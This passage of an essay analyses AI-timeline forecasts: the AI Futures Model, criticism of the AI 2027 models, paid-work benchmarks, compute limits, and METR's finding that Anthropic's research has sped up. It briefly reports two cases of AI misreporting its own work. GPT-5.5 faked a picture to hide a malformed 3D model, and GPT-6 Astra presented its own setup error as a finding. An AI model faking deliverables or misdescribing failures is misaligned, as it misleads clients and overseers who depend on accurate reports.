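Because of these problems, the August update added two other ways to set the effective compute that an AC needs. The one its authors like best is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. In its simplest form, the calculation looks a lot like the one for the time horizon:

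months to arrival = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the AC. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings. At five months each, they take 21 months, which gives May 2028.

The threshold matters much less here. The full model implies an uplift of 32 at the AC, and using that in place of 20 adds less than four months. The uncertainty is now mainly in the starting value. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4. With a starting value of 1.04 and Kokotajlo's other numbers, the AC arrives in spring 2030. With a starting value of 4 and the 3.5-month doubling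 time that the AI Futures Project derived from Anthropic's surveys, it arrives in May 2027.

Those surveys are weak evidence about the growth rate. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The authors lengthened that doubling time to 3.5 months because the later AI was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. But the first figure was a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second was a geometric mean from a different survey. Staff also probably overestimate how much AI helps them. As the authors note, a constant exaggeration would have little effect on the estimated growth rate, but one that grew with enthusiasm for the tools would make the trend look too fast. Better data may be hard to get. Filan, who worked at METR when he interviewed Lifland, said METR was struggling to measure uplift because so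 few people would agree to work without AI.

A reader of the update raised a more basic objection in the comments, asking why the amount AI speeds up programmers would tell you when a company can do without them. If AI multiplies what people do by 20 but does nothing without them, a company with no programmers would still get no programming done. The reply was that AI is already gradually taking over the work, so uplift can serve as a proxy for how close AI is to doing all of it. That's plausible for most coding, but less convincing for any small part of the job that AI can't do at all, because that part could delay full replacement while measured uplift kept rising.

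The full version of the model handles this by giving coding tasks a range of difficulty. The forecaster enters today's uplift and its growth rate, and the model calculates when AI will be able to do the whole range. Progress speeds up near the end, as fewer tasks remain that AI can't do and automated research improves the software. For Kokotajlo, this version put the median date for the AC at October 2027, seven months earlier than the simple formula, with a 10% chance by November 2026 and a 90% chance by May 2031. These figures come from the model's website, as copied out by a reader of the AI Futures Project's post.

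### Revenue as an anchor

The other new anchor is the leading AI company's revenue. The simple extrapolation of December 2025 extended the revenue trend until it equalled the world economy, but the August version ties revenue to capability. So far, annualised revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecaster guesses the company's revenue when an AC arrives, and the model converts that into the effective compute required.

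Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but the authors expected a slowdown and used five- to sevenfold. At a sixfold rate, each tenfold change in the revenue threshold moves the date by about 15 months, so the choice of threshold still matters a lot. Revenue also depends on things other than capability, such as profit margins and how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers, both of which the authors mention. Readers added that competition could hold prices down even as capability rose rapidly, and that deals in which suppliers finance their own customers could raise revenue without any gain in capability. The authors give revenue less weight than uplift because it's harder to say what level of revenue corresponds to an AC.

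Kokotajlo found that all three anchors gave basically the same date, and took this as a reason to be more confident. He had guessed the parameters without working out what they implied. Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its authors might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

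The agreement is also narrower than it looks, because the anchors differ only in how they set the effective compute an AC needs. All three use the same forecast of how fast effective compute will grow, so an error in that forecast would move all three dates together.

The new anchors did not bring the forecasters into agreement either. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave median dates for the AC of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland), even though the three used the same model and share an office and most of their evidence. Lifland's 90th percentile was October 2070.

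### The dispute over the *AI 2027* models

The newer model owes part of its shape to criticism of the older ones. *AI 2027* came with two models of when a superhuman coder would arrive. The simpler one extended the time horizon, starting from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. It gave a little under half its weight to a curve on which every doubling took 10% less time than the last. titotal wrote out the equation for that curve, which the forecast hadn't included:

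*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × (1 − α*t* ÷ *T*₀)^(log 2 ÷ log(1 − α))

Here *H*₀ is the starting horizon, *T*₀ is the first doubling time and α is 10%. The bracket reaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite at *t* = *T*₀ ÷ α, which is 45 months from the start. Neither the starting horizon nor the threshold affects that date. titotal pointed out that the curve would still give a date before the end of 2029 for a superhuman coder if the starting horizon were a nanosecond and the threshold were a trillion years.

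A Reddit user had tried something similar with the actual code. Cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a factor of 60 billion, moved the model's median to 2035, but its most likely date was still the middle of 2026. That date therefore comes from the model's curve rather than from data on today's AI.

The model also treated the 10% as certain. Lifland has since told AXRP that the team chose it crudely, because it seemed roughly reasonable. Lifland added a range of values in June 2025, and the newer model has a wide one. This addresses titotal's complaint about missing uncertainty, but it doesn't justify the middle of the range.

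titotal went through the published arguments for the curve and found them thin. One was that companies had been releasing their AIs sooner after training. But if the early AIs sat in the laboratory for longer, then the real intervals between them and recent ones were longer than the release dates suggest, and true progress was slower. Lifland agreed to drop that argument. titotal was also unconvinced that long tasks need few additional skills, since an amateur can get through a week's programming with tutorials and copied code, while a year-long project takes real experience. Neither side had data on this.

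#### Fit to the past

The *AI 2027* model also assumed that AI was already making research about 1.1 times as fast and that this factor would grow. titotal ran the same equation backwards and got a factor of about 0.6 for 2022. It should have been close to 1, the factor for research without any help from AI. Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30% between 2022 and 2024.

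The authors later found further faults in this part of the model. It ignored diminishing returns, so an AI that doubled the speed of research would have permanently doubled the rate of improvement. In practice, researchers use up the easy ideas first. Lifland gives the example of an AI that could speed up today's research a millionfold, but in a world where software is already close to its physical limits. It would make almost no progress.

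Correcting how the model treats automated research accounted for about two years of a nearly five-year shift in the forecast. With median settings, the superexponential version of the old model put the superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new model put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes the other three years in roughly equal parts to new parameter estimates, slower expected growth in computing power and staff, and counting experiments as an input to research. On this point titotal was right that the old equation was wrong, and correcting it moved the date enough to matter to anyone planning around the forecast.

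titotal also objected to a graph that the team had circulated as though it showed the forecast. It left out the two oldest AIs, and its caption described each doubling as 15% easier where the model used 10%. Lifland confirmed that the timelines model hadn't produced it. After comparing it with simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, Lifland agreed that it wasn't representative.

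The second model, which the authors preferred, began with the date when AI would match the best human on the RE-Bench tasks. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, but titotal found that the code never used it and that each forecaster had entered a date by hand. Lifland said that the curve had informed those guesses and promised to make this clear.

*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a third party's review of the dispute, traces much of the disagreement to how much a poor fit to past data should count against a forecast. It concludes that titotal demanded too close a match in several places. That conclusion has some merit. Lifland's belief that the horizon must eventually become infinite doesn't depend on whether the curve has started to bend yet, so past data can neither support it much nor refute it. But for the same reason, the data can't show when the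 bend will come, and a forecast of 2027 or 2030 depends on that timing.

The *AI 2027* team accepted several of the specific corrections but defended publishing the model. They argued that, as long as nobody has a better model, an imperfect one that people can inspect and improve is better than an unexplained date. titotal thought complexity makes things worse when the evidence is this thin. METR's data had 11 points at the time, and the *AI 2027* horizon model had about nine parameters. The AI Futures Model has far more parameters. Its equations and an interactive version are public, so it's easier to check than the old model, but a reader has to judge many more numbers before trusting the result.

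titotal's most telling demonstration needed only three parameters. It fitted two superexponential curves to METR's data, and they matched the past about equally well. By 2030, one had an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The newer model doesn't remove this problem, though the uplift anchor reduces it, because uplift should grow at something closer to a steady exponential until the AC is near.

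Filan asked Lifland whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past just as well and have the horizon become infinite in 2045. Lifland replied that this was "an unavoidable problem currently with timelines forecasting", and would remain one until people could agree on which trend to extrapolate and what its values mean.

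## What could make 2030 too early?

The dates in the last section rest on the assumption that an AI that scores well on tests can do the work those tests represent. The Remote Labor Index checks this assumption with real freelance projects. The Decoder reports that the index includes 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. They span 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and the mean was 28.9 hours, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

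### Paid projects

In the index described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an AI gets a client's brief and files and has to deliver finished work. Human evaluators compare that work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good, so a project that is nearly right doesn't raise the rate.

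In October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

A year ago the index was probably the best evidence that high test scores meant little for paid work, but that evidence is much weaker now. Although evaluators still reject almost six in ten of the best AI's projects, the odds of acceptable work have risen 27-fold in just over a year, from 1:39 to about 7:10. If the odds kept growing at that rate, the automation rate would pass 90% in August 2027.

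There are good reasons to expect it to take longer. Part of the rise came from improvements in how the AIs were run. In the July round, a second AI inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project. Those improvements can't be repeated indefinitely. The remaining projects may also require skills the AIs lack altogether.

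The July failures give some idea of which skills these are. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's ring was far better than earlier attempts, but the prongs were crude. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model and used an image generator to fake the picture that was supposed to show the model. AI models still couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game, though a skilled person can do either quickly.

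The AIs' success rates were flat or rose slightly with the time a professional had needed for a project, so the Center for AI Safety decided not to calculate a time horizon. An AI could handle year-long programming projects and still be unable to write down a tune.

The index also produced direct evidence that automatic marking can overrate new AIs. Its developers built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older AIs. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, where people accepted 8.3%. A judge has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry to spot the fake bathroom picture, and AIs are still poor at operating 3D software. The judge ranked the AIs in roughly the right order, so automatic marking is safer for comparing AIs than for deciding whether one has reached a professional standard. The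 programs that score METR's tasks check definite results, so they may not have the same fault.

### Office work and programming

Epoch AI ran a similar check on its own jobs. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading AIs tasks that the organisation's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked the results as they would an employee's. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back their work on every task.

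The AIs did better on well-defined work than on work that needed judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. A junior researcher might make the same mistake, but a good supervisor would catch it, and human-range AI would have to do the supervisor's job too.

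The easier requirements tend to be met first, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the job is automated, or that the remaining 35% will take half as long as the first 65%. But Epoch AI had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one at the first attempt. If solved tasks keep leaving the set, the average will understate progress. When Hong repeated the exercise with six AIs in November, however, all of them still fell short.

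Even in programming, a project may reject a solution that works. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a change to a real open-source program is good enough to merge. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). At its maximum computation setting, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $44.70 per task but scored lower than it did one setting down.

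Sceptics once had even stronger evidence from programming, but it is now out of date. In a METR trial between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. METR started a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025, but many developers refused to work without AI, and others held back the tasks they expected AI to speed up most (METR, 2026). Both biases make AI look less useful in the experiment than it is.

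Developers had also begun to run several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on each task a poor measure. If a developer supervises four agents for an hour and finishes four tasks, each task appears to have taken an hour. METR concluded that recent AIs speed up developers materially, and probably by more than its raw data suggest. The field evidence therefore no longer supports a later date, but it doesn't establish how large the speed-up is, because no trial of current tools is as clean as the one from 2025.

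### Slower growth in computing power

Even if the tests are accurate and the trend is real, the trend could slow if computing power stops growing at its recent rate, as Eli Lifland expects. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated the size of this effect in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*.

Like the AI Futures Model, theirs ties the time horizon to effective compute. Researchers make their methods more efficient by running experiments, and experiments also use computing power. When ideas get harder to find at a steady rate, the growth rate of efficiency settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. Training and better methods therefore both depend on computing power, and if training and experiments keep their shares of the total, then:

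future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

These are all proportional growth rates. If compute goes from quadrupling every year to doubling every year, its growth rate halves by this measure, and the horizon's doubling time becomes twice as long.

To test the idea, Whitfill and colleagues compared AIs of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the methods stay the same and only the compute changes. The horizon rose with compute along a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, with a similar slope in both families. The fit covered about four orders of magnitude but flattened somewhat at the top, and they don't consider it decisive.

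They then applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which compute keeps growing at about its past rate until around 2028 and then slows. The projected date for a one-month horizon at 50% success moved from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success, the date was seven years later than the simple trend implied.

Those dates are out of date, because they extend the old seven-month doubling time. The method still works with newer numbers. Take METR's 27-hour horizon and 3.6-month doubling time from November 2026, and suppose that the growth rate of compute halves in January 2028, so that the doubling time becomes 7.2 months:

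| Threshold | Date if compute keeps its pace | Date if its growth halves in January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| One work-month | September 2027 | September 2027 |
| One work-year | October 2028 | June 2029 |
| Ten work-years | September 2029 | June 2031 |
| A hundred work-years | September 2030 | June 2033 |

Reaching a one-work-year horizon takes 6.2 doublings. The first 3.9 take 14 months, and the slowdown stretches the remaining 2.3 from just over eight months to almost 17. The one-month horizon was delayed by four years in the original calculation, but now has no delay because it arrives before the slowdown. Forecasters who think an Automated Coder (AC) needs only a modest horizon can therefore mostly ignore this argument. For those who set the threshold at ten work-years or more, it moves the date from before 2030 to after 2030.

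Money is the clearest limit that could cause such a slowdown. The leading AI companies' revenue can't keep growing at its recent rate for long after 2030, because it would exceed the size of the world economy. Spending that depends on that revenue would have to slow too. Investors can fund growth before the revenue arrives, but only while they expect it to arrive.

Shortages of chips or electricity could slow the growth of computing before 2030. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the amount of computing a dollar buys will keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate. If chip factories couldn't meet demand, prices would rise and the same budget would buy less. A company can also have the money and the chips but no grid connection for its data centre. New factories and power lines take years to build, so a shortage that becomes visible in 2028 would be hard to fix by 2030.

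The rule that the horizon grows in proportion to compute doesn't fully fit the data so far, though. METR's trend sped up sharply in 2024, while the compute series that Whitfill and colleagues use shows steady growth through 2025. Something else must have contributed, and the new training methods behind reasoning models are the obvious candidate. Another advance of that kind could offset a slowdown in compute. Nobody can predict when one will come, but it would be odd to assume that none will.

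The model also excludes a software-only singularity, a feedback loop in which AI systems doing research improve AI so fast that progress accelerates without more computing power. Whitfill and colleagues state this and offer their forecasts only for the period before any such loop begins. If research labour, human or AI, can substitute for experiments, progress depends less on compute.

### Abilities that the trends don't track

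People learn most of a job by doing it. A new accountant finds out which clients send their receipts late and which partner hates long emails, and is far more useful after six months than on the first day. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that AIs lacked this ability and that the AI companies' own behaviour showed it. The companies were paying suppliers to build practice environments where AIs could learn to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel, which he pointed out makes little sense if an AI that can pick up such skills at work is about to arrive.

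Neither the time horizon nor the Epoch Capabilities Index would be a good measure of an AI's ability to retain what it learns from one task to the next. METR's tasks are self-contained, so forgetting everything after each one doesn't lower an AI's score, but an employer would notice the problem by the second week.

Patel still maintains in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that missing learning abilities hold AI back in real jobs, and calls it "totally wrong" to think that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. But Patel has since changed position on the date. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. On this view, AI companies can automate their research first, then use the automated researchers to work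 on whatever is still missing.

This is a serious reply to the argument about learning on the job, and it also applies to judgment on work without checkable answers, where training has less to reward. Either weakness could persist for years if people had to fix it at their usual pace, yet disappear quickly if AI research sped up greatly. But the reply works only if systems that still have those weaknesses can automate AI research. GPT-6 Astra's misreading of its own failed experiment is a small example of how the weaknesses could get in the way of that. An AI research company would need its AIs to notice such errors without a person checking.

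In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. By that definition, Mollick judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI, though it falls well behind people in many tasks. The definition leaves out physical work and dealing with people, and Mollick notes that most jobs involve more than using a computer.

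Human-range AI concerns cognitive work, so slow progress in robotics wouldn't delay it directly. An AI could diagnose a faulty boiler as well as a heating engineer even if no robot could repair it. Slow progress in robotics would delay the full automation of the economy, which people sometimes treat as the same event. It might also delay human-range AI indirectly, because part of an expert's knowledge comes from handling things, and an AI that has only read about boilers may give worse advice.

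### Erdil's case against a software explosion

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks full automation is well over a decade away, with a median of 2040. In November 2026, he debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). They agreed on more than Patel had expected. Their main disagreement was over whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave this about a 20% chance and Kokotajlo more than 50%.

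Erdil attributes most of the difference to the software-only singularity. To cause an explosion with a fixed stock of chips and outside data, the feedback loop has to continue through many orders of magnitude before it runs out, perhaps packing ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the available evidence doesn't justify much confidence that it would.

The limited supply of chips for experiments is a good reason to doubt the 2030 date. A million AI researchers with the same chips as a thousand human ones would spend much of their time waiting for experiments. They could choose better experiments, but they would still have to run them on those chips. In Lifland's model, the same bottleneck limits the gains from faster coding to 15-fold.

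Kokotajlo replied that full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. If it did, he said, current limitations such as the large amount of data AIs need to learn something would "melt away relatively quickly". Research has not yet been fully automated, so their disagreement is largely about how far to extrapolate from partial automation.

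Erdil's estimates are also weaker evidence against human-range AI by 2030 than they first appear. Full automation is a much higher bar if it includes physical jobs, and an explosion before 2029 would be both earlier and more dramatic than AI reaching the human range in 2030 through ordinary progress. Someone could accept both estimates and still think human-range AI by 2030 is more likely than not. Erdil expects much ordinary progress in 2027 alone, including AIs that can beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

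Erdil's expectations have also moved. In a 2025 conversation with Patel, he and Tamay Besiroglu argued that AGI was three decades away. The 2040 median is about 15 years earlier than that, though the two forecasts don't use identical terms.

### When the ability exists but people don't use it

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology" that will change the world at the speed of earlier general technologies such as electricity. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products companies make with it, and both from diffusion, in which people first adopt the products and then adapt their work to them. A language model is an invention, and an AI code editor is a product. A firm that reorganises its programming around the editor has reached the adaptation stage, which can come years later.

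Obstacles such as regulation and insurance mostly delay the use of an ability, not its development. If an AI could do a hospital's diagnostic work in 2030 but regulators and insurers took until 2038 to allow it, a forecast of human-range AI by 2030 would still have been right, though a forecast of mass unemployment among doctors by 2031 would have been wrong. Slow economic change is therefore weak evidence against the 2030 date, unless the change is slow because the AI can't do the job.

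The two reasons can be hard to tell apart, even in a company keen to use AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, AI agents working interactively with Anthropic's staff logged six times as many hours as the employees did. Employees produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts as they adopted the tools. But human attention became the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

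That bottleneck might not remain if the agents were as good as the best human experts, since managers don't read every page a trusted senior colleague writes. If staff read the output because the agents still make mistakes that matter, the bottleneck reflects a lack of ability, but if they read it because a contract or regulation requires a person's signature, it's purely a limit on use. Both reasons probably apply at Anthropic.

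Narayanan still holds the view, with a condition. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan 2026), presented at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, calls the framework correct and useful unless there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Narayanan isn't worried about that possibility, but it is what Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about, so the framework can't settle their dispute. Narayanan's account of slow diffusion would describe the 2030s well if the feedback loop is weak, but by its own terms it stops applying if the loop is strong.

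The normal-technology framework isn't meant to depend on any single product. After GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, some of them moved towards the normal-technology view. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* called this strange, since one release shouldn't change anyone's mind about the whole path of AI. That's fair, and it applies equally to an impressive release such as Fable 5.2. A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% on paid projects is harder to dismiss because it spans several generations of AI.

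Slow adoption can delay gains in AI capability in one way, by reducing funding. If revenue grows slowly, investors become less willing to pay for the next round of chips, which would cause the compute slowdown in the table above. The slowdown would affect AI companies' own research later than the rest of the economy, because a company can use a new AI on its own code before selling it to anyone.

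## What could make 2030 too late?

Human-range AI might come well before 2030, mainly because of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

The loop can speed up or die away, depending on how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Suppose a new AI doubles a company's research effort. If the next improvement of the same size needs 1.5 times as much effort as the last one, it takes 25% less time. If it needs three times as much effort, it takes 50% longer.

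Tom Davidson, in *Updates from METR report* (2026), breaks the loop into three stages, and a weakness in any of them weakens the whole loop. Better AI has to get more research work done, the extra work has to raise total research effort (which also depends on experiments), and the extra effort has to produce better AI.

### Faster staff and faster progress

Forecasters describe the loop's present strength as the AI-attributable acceleration, the factor by which AI's contribution speeds up AI progress compared with the historical rate. After METR's November assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project put this factor at 1.7. Speeding up progress that much takes far more than making every researcher 1.7 times as productive, because part of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't provide, and researchers also need computing power to test their ideas.

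Take an invented company that gets half its progress from larger training runs and half from better methods. Suppose the rate at which its methods improve is proportional to the square root of staff speed times computing power for experiments. If the growth of computing power doesn't change, the results are:

| Speed of staff | Pace of improvement in methods | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
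| 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 |

Staff who work 1.7 times as fast raise the overall pace by only 15%. They would have to work almost six times as fast to make the overall pace 1.7 times as fast.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, does a similar calculation for a doubled overall pace and gets a staff speed-up of roughly four to nine times. Cotra also considers an effect the table leaves out, which is that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner while the human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate. AI therefore has to help more and more just to keep progress at the new pace, and after several months the necessary speed-up might be about tenfold. Cotra compares this to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside, which is far more useful than giving each one nine colleagues.

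### What METR found at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic didn't pay METR, but gave it free use of Anthropic's AI for the work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

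The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and includes unreleased AIs. Scores rose by 15 points a year before October 2025 and by 29 points a year afterwards, according to *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. METR estimated that the new rate was 1.9 times the old one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

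The interval doesn't account for uncertainty about METR's method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including AIs from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR offered for the lower number. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look too steep, or its AIs may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' AIs. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising.

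The lower estimate fits the public record better. If the public index had risen at 1.4 times its usual 14 points a year since October 2025, the best score would now be about six points above the old trend. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 is five to seven points above it. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public AIs could argue that scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and that the pace did not change lastingly. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased AIs make that hard to believe.

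Even at the lower estimate, 1.4 times the old rate, progress would reach the old trend's end-of-2030 level in late 2029. At 1.9 times the old rate, it would reach that level in early 2029. These dates hold whatever caused the speedup, as long as the new pace lasts.

#### How much of it was due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was causing most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%", but thought other factors had probably helped start it in late 2025.

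Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the pace of progress nearly doubled in 2024, when AI was doing very little AI research. A doubling therefore doesn't by itself show that the feedback loop caused it, and METR's reasons for thinking the loop did are mostly secret.

METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about that split.

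METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. Its conclusion deserves some weight because its staff reached it after seeing the hidden evidence. But METR wrote that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the 80% figure is best treated as an informed guess.

#### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, Anthropic reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause of the increase.

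In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the effect of AI at less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July AIs was low, but thought it plausible that those AIs had already crossed the threshold.

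In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current models. This doesn't confirm Cotra's reading of METR's assessment, which was that the acceleration was already large enough. The filing is closer to a forecast, from a company that has seen its unreleased AIs but was also preparing to sell shares.

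### Six ways to date a Superhuman AI Researcher

On 10 November, the AI Futures Project published a forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland and colleagues said METR's assessment influenced the forecast more than any other single factor.

The factor of 1.7 follows approximately from METR's numbers. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal, and crediting AI with 80% of that increase gives about 0.7. Different inputs change the result a lot. With METR's all-developer figure of 1.4 and half the increase credited to AI, the factor is only 1.2.

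They used six methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive:

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's levels of research automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
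| AI Futures Model, filtered to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

**Research taste.** This method extends the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line. The two dates differ in whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the parameters. The method assumes that the recent pace will last, whatever caused it, with no further speed-up from the automation feedback loop.

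**Labour uplift.** The authors exponentially extrapolate the speed-up that staff say they get from AI. They think this may be too cautious, partly because it leaves out the effect of automation on progress, but they also think staff may exaggerate the speed-up. This is the only method that gives a date in 2028.

**Automation levels.** Anthropic published a graph of how the share of its research and development tasks at each level of AI automation has changed. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated the data and found that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and could be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. But companies tend to automate the easy tasks first, so the last few per cent, which a SAR must also do, could take much longer than the extrapolation implies.

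If research sped up as much as METR thinks, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must now add more to uplift than it used to. To use invented numbers, if ten points once multiplied uplift by 1.2 and now multiply it by 1.5, the method would project that the next ten will multiply it by 1.8. The December date is based on what staff reported about their uplift over the past year. The July date is based on the assumption that AI wasn't automating anything meaningful a year ago, which puts the whole speed-up into twelve months and makes the trend steeper. Either way, the method extrapolates a change in a growth rate from very little history.

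Davidson's toy model gives superintelligence in about a year if there is a software-only singularity. A SAR would have to come earlier, so some time in 2027. Readers who share Ege Erdil's doubts about such a singularity won't accept this date.

Among the AI Futures Model's simulations in which the AI-attributable acceleration was about 1.7 in November 2026, the median SAR date was February 2027. Adding the requirement that the acceleration be 1.2 in May 2026 moved the date later, because a higher starting point in May implies slower growth. In most of the runs that met the November condition, the acceleration was below 1.2 in May and AI then improved very rapidly.

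### A result that the model had nearly ruled out

The model had last been updated in August. Of its three sets of settings, Daniel Kokotajlo's gave the fastest progress, and even with those, the model put the chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7 in November at less than 4%.

A miss like this could be chance, but it is also a reason to trust the model less. Suppose someone was 80% confident in the model in August and thought an acceleration of 1.7 had a 30% chance if the model was wrong. If that acceleration then happened, their confidence in the model should fall to about 35%.

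The February date is hard to rely on for the same reason. The filter assumes that the model is basically right and that the real world is one of its rare fast runs. In the typical run that passes the filter, AI's research taste had matched a median human researcher's by September 2026. But METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR's finding doesn't contradict the filtered runs, since someone can match a median researcher without making breakthroughs. It does suggest that the real speed-up may have come from elsewhere, such as faster coding or more computing power for experiments. In that case, AI's research taste could be further behind than in the filtered runs, and a SAR further away.

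Lifland and colleagues looked for explanations in the model's settings and structure, but reached no strong conclusions. The 1.7 figure could also be too high. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so the AI Futures Project wasn't alone in its surprise. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised, and pointed out that six weeks earlier, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

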